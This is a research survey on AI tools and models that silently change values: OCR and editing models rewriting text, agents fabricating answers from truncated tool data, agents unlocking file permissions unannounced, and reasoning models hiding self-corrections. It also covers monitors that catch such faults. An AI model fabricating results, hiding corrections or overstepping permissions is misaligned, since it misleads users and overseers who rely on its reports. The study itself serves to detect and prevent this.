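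In this example, "approved" and "rejected" keep their original odds of 7 to 3, but the odds can change when outputs span several tokens. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, under a rule that exactly one digit must be 1. The valid outputs are 001, 010 and 100. They are equally likely in the unconstrained model, so each should have a probability of 1/3 under the rule. But the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, because both can lead to a valid output. After a 1 there is only one way to finish, so 100 gets a probability of 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. *AdapTrack* (2025) proposes the natural standard that any two valid outputs should keep the odds they had in the unconstrained model.

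Researchers disagree about how much harm this does in practice. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls α the "feasible mass" and measures the distortion at each step as log(1/α). This is zero when every likely token is allowed, and about 2.3 in the expense example (using natural logarithms). In one test, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and give the answer directly in JSON. It answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When allowed to draft in ordinary text first, it gave the correct answer, 14. On a set of school mathematics problems, drafting first raised a small model's score from 15.2% to 39.0%.

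Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, attribute most of the apparent harm from constrained decoding in earlier work to differences in prompts and formats. They tested open models from four families, keeping the prompt and expected format the same with and without the constraint, and found that constrained decoding matched or beat ordinary generation. They also offer a short proof. Because α is never more than 1, dividing the probability of the right answer by α can't make that answer less likely. Their scoring somewhat favors constrained decoding, because it counts a right answer in an unreadable format as wrong.

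The two results conflict less than they seem to. Nguyen and colleagues' proof covers only the final answer, with the model's reasoning taken as given, whereas Reddy and colleagues' model had to answer before it had reasoned at all. Nguyen and colleagues accept that reasoning inside JSON can be worse than reasoning freely. So a developer can probably use constrained decoding safely for the answer, as long as the model can reason freely first.

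The proof also assumes that the constraint permits the right answer. If the expense claim is unclear, the schema rules out the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this exception, which is the most important one for anyone relying on the result.

Strictly speaking, the software corrected nothing in the expense example. The model never wrote "unclear", so there is no raw output to keep. The software could instead record α and the most likely forbidden token at the point where the model chose its answer. An auditor who read "α = 0.10, blocked: unclear, 0.90" would see that the model had favored "unclear" but the software had blocked it.

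An average of α over the whole reply would be much less useful. Reddy and colleagues found values near zero at the start of a JSON reply, only because the model was more likely to open with a word such as "Ok" than with a bracket. The record therefore has to keep α for answers separate from α for punctuation. These probabilities are available only in the software that runs the model, so developers who rent a model depend on the provider to pass them on. A simpler remedy, which any developer can use, is to add "unclear" to the list of allowed answers.

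### Products that rewrite unsupported statements

Some products change the content of a reply as well as its format. Groundedness correction compares a model's text with source documents and rewrites statements that the documents don't support. Microsoft announced a preview of such a feature in September 2024, after customers asked what they could do with unsupported text besides block it.

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* gives the example of a medical summary that gives a patient's name as Kevin when it is Jane in the source. The service returns the corrected sentence, "The patient name is Jane." It also flags unsupported content and returns the passage at fault and the proportion of the text affected. The application supplied the original text, so its developer can show the correction or log it. Unless the developer does so, the patient's doctor will see only "Jane."

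In another of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate and the model answers 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", and the corrected reply is "The interest rate is 4.5%." The correction matches the figure in the source but drops the date, so a customer who asks a year later may get an old rate presented as the current one. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, Microsoft presented the feature as a way to bring text into line with its sources, without promising that the result would be accurate.

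The correction feature was still a preview in May 2026. In September 2026, the software company MuleSoft described groundedness detection in its documentation as available only in preview versions and certain regions. The correction feature relied on two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a schedule Microsoft published in June 2026 listed both for retirement on October 1, 2026. Unless Microsoft has since moved the feature to a newer model, it can no longer work as documented.

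Vectara, which sells search and question-answering software, offers a similar product. Its *Correct Hallucinations API Definition* describes a response containing both the original and the corrected text. *Hallucination correction* adds that callers get a description of what changed and why, so Vectara's corrections are among the better documented on the market.

Vectara's own example shows a correction that leaves unsupported claims in place. A summary lists France, Britain, Italy and Japan as the main negotiators of the Treaty of Versailles, but the only source document supplied mentions the United States and none of those four. The corrector replaces Japan with the United States and keeps the other three. The new list is historically accurate, but the summary was supposed to be checked against the document, which still doesn't support it.

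If the corrector finds no support for any of the text, it returns an empty string and an explanation. Applications need to handle this case explicitly, because displaying the empty correction would show the user a blank reply, and falling back on the original would publish the text that the corrector rejected.

Developers choose how much of this users see. When it launched the product, Vectara suggested several ways to display corrections, from "Seamless Correction", which only substitutes the new text, to a version that highlights every edit and explains it on request.

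## Tools that correct the text they were asked to copy

Unlike a correction product, a tool that copies text, such as a program that transcribes scanned pages or recorded speech, should not change it. But many of these tools now run on language models and sometimes correct the text while copying it.

If a page reads "prbolem" and a tool transcribes it as "problem", the tool has corrected the spelling but introduced an error into the copy. Anyone who still has the page, which corresponds to the raw output here, can check the transcript against it. A reader who has only the transcript can't tell that the writer made a mistake.

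### Why a likely word replaces a real one

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of text into text. Traditional OCR programs identify characters mostly by their shapes. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, writes its transcript one token at a time. Each token depends on both the image and how likely that token is to follow the preceding text.

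A simplified calculation shows how the expectation can win:

odds of "problem" over "prbolem" = (how much better it fits the image) × (how much likelier it is in ordinary text)

Suppose the image fits "problem" only 1/1,000 as well as "prbolem", but "problem" is 50,000 times more likely to appear in a text. The odds are then 50 to 1 in favor of "problem", even though every letter is legible. The numbers are invented, and a model doesn't do this calculation explicitly. A random string such as "xkpmewqi" should be less likely to be corrected, because no common word looks much like it.

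Choosing the likely word helps a tool copy a blurred page when that word is the right one, but it does harm when it removes errors that readers need as evidence. A misspelling in an anonymous letter may help identify its author, and a wrong dose in a doctor's note may explain what happened to the patient. Historians also use spelling to identify authors and date documents.

Hesitations in speech can be evidence too. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (Wormald and Harrington, 2026) gives the example "he was- he wore a bla- dark grey coat". A transcript that tidied this to "he wore a dark grey coat" would hide that the speaker started to say another word, quite possibly "black". Wormald and Harrington tested CrisperWhisper, a speech recognizer designed to keep such hesitations, on about five minutes of speech from each of thirteen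 young men. It got 93% of the "uh"s and "um"s right, but only 30–56% of the repeated or broken-off words.

Speech recognizers can be unpredictable about which hesitations they transcribe. This matters because doctors can use patterns of hesitation as signs of neurological and speech disorders, according to *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger, 2026). The paper attributes the unpredictability to training data that mixes word-for-word transcripts with tidied ones, without labeling which is which. When the researchers trained a recognizer on such mixtures, it kept some hesitations and dropped others, and users had no setting to control this. Labeling the transcripts largely solved the problem. With only 10% of the training transcripts word-for-word, the recognizer scored 2 out of 100 at reproducing hesitations without labels and about 80 with them.

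### A test with misspelled pages

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) built the FaithC4 test to measure rewriting in OCR. They took 1,455 passages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters, and turned each passage into a clean one-page document. In English, "standard" might become "sdanartd" (scrambled letters), "stsndord" (similar-looking letters) or "xkpmewqi" (random letters). The right answer was always the altered text exactly as it appeared.

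They compared 15 systems by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words on the page. The table gives the rise in that rate when English pages contained altered words:

| Type of system | Number tested | Rise in word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional OCR | 2 | 0.1–0.7 points |
| Vision-language models built for OCR | 5 | 0.1–3.4 points |
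| General-purpose vision-language models, except Gemini-3-Flash | 7 | 0.6–6.9 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1 | at most 0.2 points |

Lee and colleagues think this order reflects how strongly each type of system relies on predicting likely text. But Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model from Google and presumably among the best language models in the test, copied English about as faithfully as traditional OCR. Evidently, a model that predicts language well doesn't necessarily rewrite what it copies. The order is also much less clear in Chinese, where the errors of one general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-4B, did not rise at all. In Korean, even Gemini-3-Flash's errors rose by 1.3 to 2.1 points.

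The paper also reports how often each system restored the original word, but its wording is misleading. It describes Qwen3.5-4B as a model that "rewrites 27.4% of perturbed words", and gives 58.6% for olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for OCR. These are almost certainly shares of the *errors* on altered words. Every published category is a type of error, and the categories add up to 100% for every system. If they covered all the altered words, Tesseract, a traditional OCR program, would have got every one of them wrong, but its word error rate on scrambled pages rose by only 0.17 points.

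Multiplying each share by the system's error rate on altered words gives a rough estimate of how many altered words it restored. These figures are for scrambled English:

| System | Errors on clean pages | Errors on altered words | Share of those that restored the original | Altered words restored (estimate) | Errors on unaltered words nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.40% | 0.69% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |
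| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.35% | 0.60% | 0% | 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73% | 3.37% | 24.0% | 0.8% | 2.45% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.35% | 3.00% | 27.4% | 0.8% | 2.18% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.40% | 3.95% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 2.93% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 0.42% | 4.81% | 58.6% | 2.8% | 3.76% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1.34% | 10.40% | 46.4% | 4.8% | 7.89% |

Silent restoration was much rarer than the paper's wording suggests, and the damage to the rest of the page was larger. A scrambled page had about 44 altered words and 555 unaltered ones. Qwen3.5-4B restored about one altered word every three pages, but made about ten extra errors per page in the unaltered words. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unaltered words was 7.3 times its rate on clean pages.

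Lee and colleagues suspect that the spread and the rewriting share a cause, because models that did more of one tended to do more of the other. They did not test this directly. The shared cause may be that an odd word disrupts the model's predictions of the words that follow.

They also highlighted single words on 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read them. It restored 4.9% of the scrambled words and 6.0% of those with similar-looking letters, but none of the random strings, as the simple calculation would predict. Internal measurements showed that the model attended more to a scrambled word than to the same word spelled normally, so it was probably not overlooking the misspelling. It restored 8–10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. This pattern rests on only 20 restored words, so the exact cutoff may not hold up.

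Lee and colleagues reduced the extra errors of two models by roughly 30–50% by adding an instruction to copy everything exactly and correct nothing. However, both models made slightly more errors on clean pages with the instruction than without it.

FaithC4 is a limited guide to real archives. Its pages are clean digital images, and it altered only words made of letters, so it gives no rates for doses, dates or sums of money.

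In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic texts and found the same divide between vision-language models and traditional programs. At the highest level of alteration, character errors rose by 11 to 42 points for five vision-language models and by 3 to 6 points for two traditional programs. The researchers say this is consistent with the models repairing the text, but caution that the models might simply be worse at reading unfamiliar strings.

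### What accuracy scores miss

Ordinary OCR tests use pages of correctly spelled text, so they can't distinguish a tool that copies from one that corrects. Both produce the same transcript. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B each got 0.35% of words wrong on clean pages, but one was far more faithful than the other on altered pages.

Tests on real, faulty documents are of limited help because an average score gives every wrong character the same weight. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 systems on 175 pages from an archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973–1985. Human rights investigators use such records to identify victims and reconstruct what the state did to them. The vision-language models did best by the usual measure, character error rate (CER). Qwen 3.6 got 1.7% of characters wrong on the median page, against 5.7% for DocTR, the best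 traditional program.

The researchers found that models had corrected some of the typists' misspellings in the transcripts and kept others. Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" (*abejas*, bees) but kept "permamentes" (*permanentes*), although its instructions were to preserve the spelling. A reader can't tell whether any given spelling, correct or not, is the typist's or the model's. If the model had corrected every misspelling, the reader would at least know not to rely on the transcript for the typist's spelling.

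The models also added people to lists of names, even where the print was clear, and elsewhere replaced one person or country with another, mostly in legible passages. These are new errors rather than corrections, but they come from the same tendency to produce plausible text. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026) cites a similar case, in which models trained to transcribe and standardize middle names on birth certificates could invent one for a person who had none.

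On a page of 2,000 characters, replacing a six-letter surname with another of the same length adds at most 0.3 percentage points to the error rate. DocTR would typically get about 115 characters wrong on that page, but many of those errors would look wrong. A historian who sees "Gonzaiez" will probably check the scan, but has no reason to if the tool has substituted a different, correctly spelled surname. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these substitutions but do not count them, so their frequency is unknown.

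### Gene names in Excel

Spreadsheets caused similar damage long before language models did. By default, Microsoft Excel turns text that looks like a date into a date, so the gene name SEPT2 becomes 2-Sep and MARCH1 becomes 1-Mar. Like the imagined heart-rate app, Excel replaces a true value with a more usual one, even though there was no fault to correct.

Spreadsheet software converts some gene names to dates, a problem researchers first described in 2004. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) reports converted names in spreadsheets attached to 704 of 3,597 papers with gene lists (19.6%), drawn from 18 journals. In 166 of the 987 affected files, nothing else could identify the original gene. MARC1 and MARCH1 both become 1-Mar, for example, so the date alone doesn't show which gene the researchers meant.

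The publicity did little to reduce these errors. In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) found them in 30.9% of papers with gene lists from 2014 to 2020 (3,436 of 11,117), with no clear decline over those years. The figure is higher than the earlier one partly because they searched a wider range of journals and also caught dates that had turned into five-digit numbers. Some scientists argue that the errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions. But Abeysooriya and colleagues see them as a symptom of a larger problem, because errors in big spreadsheets "occur silently" and are hard to audit.

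The committee that names human genes eventually renamed some of them. SEPT1 became SEPTIN1, and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. The committee explains on *Genenames.org* that advising people to change their Excel settings could not solve such a widespread problem. Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, put the number of renamed human genes at 27.

The old names took time to disappear. *Gene Updater*, a paper about a tool that restores converted names, reports that a check of files published in June 2022 still found date errors in 28 of the 81 that contained gene names.

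In October 2023, nineteen years after the first report, Microsoft broadly released settings that turn off the conversions. Fifadra, a product manager on the Excel team, also described an optional warning that appears before Excel converts numbers in certain files. But the conversions remain on by default, according to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*, so they still affect users who don't know about the settings.

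Because Excel follows fixed rules, researchers could count the gene names it had changed to dates. Anyone who sorts a column of gene names will see the dates at the top. There is no comparable way to find a surname that a language model has replaced with another surname.

### Light edits that change the argument

People also ask language models to tidy their own writing, and often get back more changes than they asked for. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The essays dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, and the students had also revised them by hand, which provided a comparison. When asked for only minimal edits, the models increased adjective use by 40–87% and reduced pronoun use by 31–56%. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than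 5%.

Some edits altered the argument. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A Claude Haiku model, asked to fix only the grammar, changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the student's comparison, so the reason no longer supports the conclusion, which the model kept. The student could spot the change by tracking changes or comparing the result with the first draft, but a teacher who received only the edited essay could not.

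One weakness of the experiment is that the models also received an expert's comments on each essay, and the expert sometimes called for changes to the content, which conflicts with a request for light edits. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the models changed the emotional language even more when they had no comments. All three models were also relatively small and fast, so larger ones might follow the request more closely.

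Stronger models still damage documents when the edits are complex. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense and then merging it again. After 20 edits, three leading models of early 2026 had corrupted an average of about 25% of the content. That figure can't be applied to a request to fix some commas, but it shows how errors accumulate when nobody checks the document between edits.

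Clearer instructions seem to help with editing as they do with transcription. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) reports that models asked to repair code also change more than they need to, but change less when explicitly told to preserve the original.

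## Models that replace a wrong value without saying so

A tool that copies text should leave the errors in. It is harder to say what a model should do when a tool gives it a wrong number partway through a problem. The model can accept the number, report that it looks wrong, or override it with its own figure, as when the model replaced the rigged calculator's 57 with 15.

A model can correct a wrong value only if it can recall or calculate the right one. It can add 10 and 5, for example, but it can't work out how many customers are in a company's database. So models probably correct wrong values mostly in arithmetic and familiar facts, and leave them unchanged elsewhere.

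### Broken calculators

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, each with a wrong result from a calculator. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25. The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it. In the worst case, a model's accuracy was 47% lower than it was without a calculator.

A short disclaimer in the prompt, warning that the tool could be wrong and asking the model to verify its output, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% (with step-by-step reasoning in both cases). GPT-4's accuracy rose from 86% to 89%.

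Models were better at spotting a wrong result than at replacing it. Without step-by-step reasoning or a disclaimer, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer to only 23% of the problems with a faulty result. But when it only had to accept or reject results, half of which were faulty, it judged 79% of them correctly. Models also detected errors more easily in problems they could solve alone, and much less often when the correct answer was above a million.

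The accuracy scores depend only on whether the model's answer was right. A model that replaced 21 with 25 without mentioning the change scored the same as one that also reported that the calculator was broken. The test therefore shows that models can override a faulty tool, but it doesn't measure how often they report doing so.

### Four agents and nine kinds of fault

Kaynar and colleagues, whose agent reported $32,000 of revenue from half a file, tested agents on longer tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. They gave four agents 30 tasks and made a tool call in each run go wrong in one of nine ways. Every task had a second way to reach the answer. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs.

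A separate model compared each final answer with the known right one. An answer was "correct" if it gave the right result, "fabricated" if it asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and an "honest failure" if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
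| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so an agent that copes well with faults isn't necessarily honest when it fails. The kind of fault also made a large difference:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
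| Truncated data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program stopped with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Agents usually report when they can't open a file, but when they receive only half of one, they often treat it as the whole file. The 38.3% figure probably understates how often this happens, because in 84 of the 307 runs where the truncation fault fired, there was nothing to cut and the agent received intact data.

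The rate of "correct" results doesn't measure disclosure, because it counts valid workarounds whether or not the agent mentioned them. In one variation, the researchers let agents change the permissions on locked files, and DeepSeek's share of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The owner of a locked file would probably want to know that an agent had unlocked it.

### Silent ingestion

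Kaynar and colleagues found that when a call visibly kept failing, agents that retried it three or more times fabricated data in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or not at all. This is the opposite of what one might expect if repeated failures drove agents to fabricate.

The researchers explain this as silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data as valid on first contact and builds its answer on it. When the data was truncated or malformed, agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 91% of runs. To check whether the data itself was responsible, they kept the tool and the moment of failure fixed and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result and 16.0% after a plain denial.

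Other studies also find that agents' behavior depends mostly on whether a tool explicitly signals its failure. In experiments by Sethi and colleagues, this accounted for almost all the variation in behavior. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. Even the lower figure overstates how often they detected the wrong value, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong.

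Reasoning before acting can help an agent notice that a result looks incomplete. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, the fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with truncated data. Correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, so the reasoning had mainly led agents to fail honestly instead of fabricating.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, so training for reasoning doesn't necessarily make models better at noticing faults. This is compatible with the result from taking reasoning away from one agent, because comparing two models with different training is a different experiment.

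Kaynar and colleagues also tested an honesty instruction, which told agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value. This cut fabrication from 15% to 6% when the tool denied permission, but with truncated data the rate was 40%, slightly higher than without the instruction. Truncated data can look complete, which gives the agent no sign that the instruction applies. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, an instruction to check each result didn't improve detection either.

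### Checking answers against tool outputs

A separate system can check the agent's answers instead. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that combines a stronger model with ordinary code. One check rejects an answer if none of its main values appears in any tool output. Another recalculates totals and averages from the rows the agent retrieved. The agent then gets one chance to revise. With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

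With truncated data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the checks in code alone did not reduce it. In the revenue example, a program that adds up the same half of the rows also gets 32,000 dollars, so the wrong answer passes the check. The monitor's stronger model was little help because it is used only after an error appears, and truncated data produces no error.

When the model silently overrode the calculator, the user received 15, which is right but appears in no tool output, so the monitor's first check would probably reject it. Comparing answers with tool outputs therefore works fairly well for finding values that a model has replaced, but poorly for finding wrong values that it has accepted.

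### Testing the tool with extra queries

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes a way to catch some of these accepted values. It covers online services that return a plausible answer to a different question from the one the agent asked. For example, if a request misnames a filter, many services ignore the filter and count everything. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned a count of 2,921,148 when the correct count was 4,225. Of the 15 public research services tested, 11 had at least one silent fault, such as an ignored filter or a page with fewer records than the request asked for.

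The response looks normal, so inspecting it more carefully doesn't help. The researchers instead tested a property that must hold if the service applies its filters correctly:

(records that meet A and B) + (records that meet A but not B) = (records that meet A)

Suppose 240 samples in a catalog passed quality control, and 90 of these are tumor samples. A working service returns 90 for "passed and tumor", 150 for "passed and not tumor" and 240 for "passed". The first two counts add up to the third, so the check succeeds. If the service ignores the tumor filter, it returns 240 for all three queries. Since 240 + 240 is not 240, the check fails, which reveals the error without needing the correct counts.

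SilentGuard is part of the harness, the software that runs the agent's tool calls. It sends the extra queries itself and repeats a failed check once. If the count fails again, SilentGuard withholds it from the agent and does not accept an unverified count as the final answer.

The researchers tested this on seven open models, which had to count records in an artificial catalog where the fault repeated on every call. They also tried several weaker measures:

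| What happened to the count | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| A second model gave advice, without seeing the extra counts | 71.7% |
| A second model could block the count, without seeing the extra counts | 70.8% |
| A second model gave advice after seeing the extra counts | 71.2% |
| A second model could block the count after seeing the extra counts | 6.1% |
| The harness warned the agent that the count had failed the check | 70.1% |
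| The same warning, with permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| SilentGuard withheld the count | 1.7% |

A second model that saw only the response had no evidence for judging the count, so giving it the power to block the count made little difference. When it also saw the extra counts, it flagged 82.4% of faulted runs, but the agents still reported the flagged number in 77.4% of those cases.

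The warnings did affect the agents, whose stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43. But the agents mostly still gave the number, and only 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. A user would therefore usually have received a suspect count with no sign that it had failed a check.

Permission to abstain greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but their share still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Three newer OpenAI models varied just as much. A warning cut GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers from 89.4% of runs with no check to 11.3%, but GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse with the same warning, at 63.2%. With SilentGuard, none of the three gave more than 1.4% wrong answers.

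SilentGuard gets these results mostly by refusing to answer. In the faulted runs on the open models, 95.8% of answers were "cannot be determined", and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, partly because the check can fail even when the reported count happens to be right. The researchers estimate that if a quarter of calls were faulty, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while agents without it would answer 90% and get 24.6% wrong. The trade-off looks good for a clinical database but less so for a shopping assistant.

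The check also misses any fault that leaves the total unchanged. For example, if a filter for batch 1 also matches batches 10 to 19, the extra records move from the "not batch 1" count to the "batch 1" count, and the two still add up to the right total. On six kinds of fault that the researchers devised after finishing SilentGuard, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

They also tested a version that repaired counts by computing them another way. On the same six faults, it returned more correct counts than SilentGuard (79 against 41 out of 216), but also more wrong ones (102 against 53). It marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. For one fault, in which part of the database timed out, the service's own count was right on 16 of 36 tasks before repair and only 2 after. Users could not tell these wrong repairs from the good ones, so the researchers recommend repairing only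 the kinds of fault that a check can confirm.

A simpler measure worked better on real services: having the harness reject any filter name that the service didn't publish. When agents received documentation with one filter name slightly wrong, they gave a wrong count 89.8% of the time. With the check in place, wrong answers fell to 21.0% and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 70.8%, probably because the rejection message often listed the valid names. An agent that sees an error can often fix its own request, so the check is a modern example of Bainbridge's advice that systems should fail obviously.

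### Errors planted in a model's reasoning

Models can also correct their own mistakes without saying so. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors at the start of a model's reasoning trace and let the model continue.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted reasoning included the line 3 + 4 = 6. The model continued from this line, calculated that 10 eggs were left and concluded that Janet makes $20. Its final answer then used 3 + 4 = 7 without mentioning the change and gave the correct amount, $18.

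Phan and colleagues use the term "hidden self-correction" for cases where a model replaces a wrong value without saying so. They tested three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. In 55–78% of cases, the reasoning stayed wrong to the end but the final answer was right. The models corrected the error openly in fewer than 6% of cases. On harder problems, hidden self-correction occurred in 41–59% of cases.

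Another model, Qwen3-4B, by contrast, recovered openly within its reasoning in 42.7% of the school problems and silently in 20.1%. On the harder problems, it recovered openly in 81.9%. So silent recovery isn't inevitable in reasoning models.

The right answers could have come from memory, because these problems are public and the models may have seen them in training. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new numbers and names. The model might also have ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem afresh. They tested this by hiding the question, so that only the faulty reasoning was left, and separately by making the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The table gives the share of runs with wrong reasoning and a right answer:

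| Model | Original test | Rewritten problems | Question hidden | "Based on my thinking above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 55.1% | 68.5% | 41.4% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 77.4% | 71.2% | 62.0% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 74.0% | 71.6% | 66.8% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 48.7% | 12.1% | 12.2% |

The rewritten problems make it very unlikely that memorized answers explain the effect. The other two controls are less decisive. With the question hidden, the duck trace still contained "3 + 4" and the total of 16 eggs, so the model could have redone the sums while writing its answer and reached the right result without ever detecting the error.

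The researchers have some evidence that the models did notice. They recorded a model's internal activity while it wrote answers that recovered from a planted error, and subtracted the average activity from runs with correct reasoning. The difference, which they call a critique vector, can be added back to the model's activity at a chosen strength:

new activity = old activity + α × critique vector

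Adding the vector with α = 1 raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, while α = −1 lowered it to slightly above 50%. Adding the vector also made models somewhat better at finding mistakes in other solutions. This suggests that the vector is related to error detection, though it may also capture other effects of starting from a faulty trace.

Hidden self-correction also depended on how much opportunity a model had to correct itself openly. When the researchers added the word "Wait" after the planted error, hidden self-correction on the school problems fell to 22–31% in the DeepSeek models, because they corrected more errors in the trace itself. When the researchers ended the reasoning right after the error, hidden self-correction in Qwen3-4B rose to 80.5%. On the harder problems, though, "Wait" made hidden self-correction slightly more common.

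### Do models do this without planted errors?

Phan and colleagues also ran the models on the original problems, without planted errors. The models reasoned wrongly but then gave the right answer in at most 1.9% of these runs. This was rare partly because their reasoning was seldom wrong. On the school problems, when their reasoning did reach a wrong conclusion, the models recovered in roughly 5–11% of runs, still far below the rate with planted errors.

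Models can probably correct a planted error more easily than one of their own because the planted error is a mistake in arithmetic they can easily do. A model's own errors more often come from misunderstanding the problem, and it will probably misunderstand it again when it writes the answer.

This comparison leaves out mistakes that a model fixes partway through its reasoning, since the reasoning still reaches the right conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports a search for these mistakes, called restoration errors, in five ordinary models on about 23,000 math and physics problems. In one example, GPT-4o had to work out how many bananas were in a basket that held twice as many as the 70 already eaten. It first wrote y = 2 × y, which makes no sense, and two steps later used y = 2 × 70 = 140 without comment.

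An automated evaluator flagged restoration errors in at most 0.12% of correct answers to the school problems. On competition math, the rate was 0.4–2.1%. The researchers attributed even these cases to memorization.

Neither the count nor the explanation is very reliable. Some of the flagged steps are hardly errors, such as Llama 3.3's statement that a javelin thrower should stand at least one foot beyond the reach of a dragon's flames. The evidence of memorization is also weak, since it consists mainly of models reciting old problems from the Putnam competition, which was not among the sets searched. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a failed attempt to automate a similar judgment and uses recoveries labeled by hand instead.

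The researchers raised a number in the reasoning by either 1 or 101 and labeled the results by hand. All three models they tested recovered more often from the larger, more obvious error. GPT-4 also became more likely to announce the correction, but in Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 the increase came mainly from silent recoveries. An instruction to be "careful to notice and fix any mistakes" led all three models to announce more of their corrections.

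The evidence shows that models can correct themselves silently, and that some do so very often when someone plants a simple error. The evidence that this is common in ordinary use is much weaker, at least in math. Little comparable evidence exists for law, medicine or business, where it is harder to tell which step in a trace is wrong.

### What a reviewer can learn from a trace

The trace of the duck problem would lead a reviewer to expect an answer of $20, but the final answer shows correct working and no sign of trouble. A reviewer has to compare the two to see the correction, so it's worth checking that the answer matches the trace's conclusion. This requires the full trace, which many providers don't supply, and a summary may leave out the faulty line.

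The comparison won't reveal restoration errors, because a trace with this kind of error still ends with the right conclusion. To find them, the reviewer has to follow each step and check that later steps use the values that earlier ones produced. In the banana problem, the reviewer has to notice that 140 doesn't follow from y = 2 × y.

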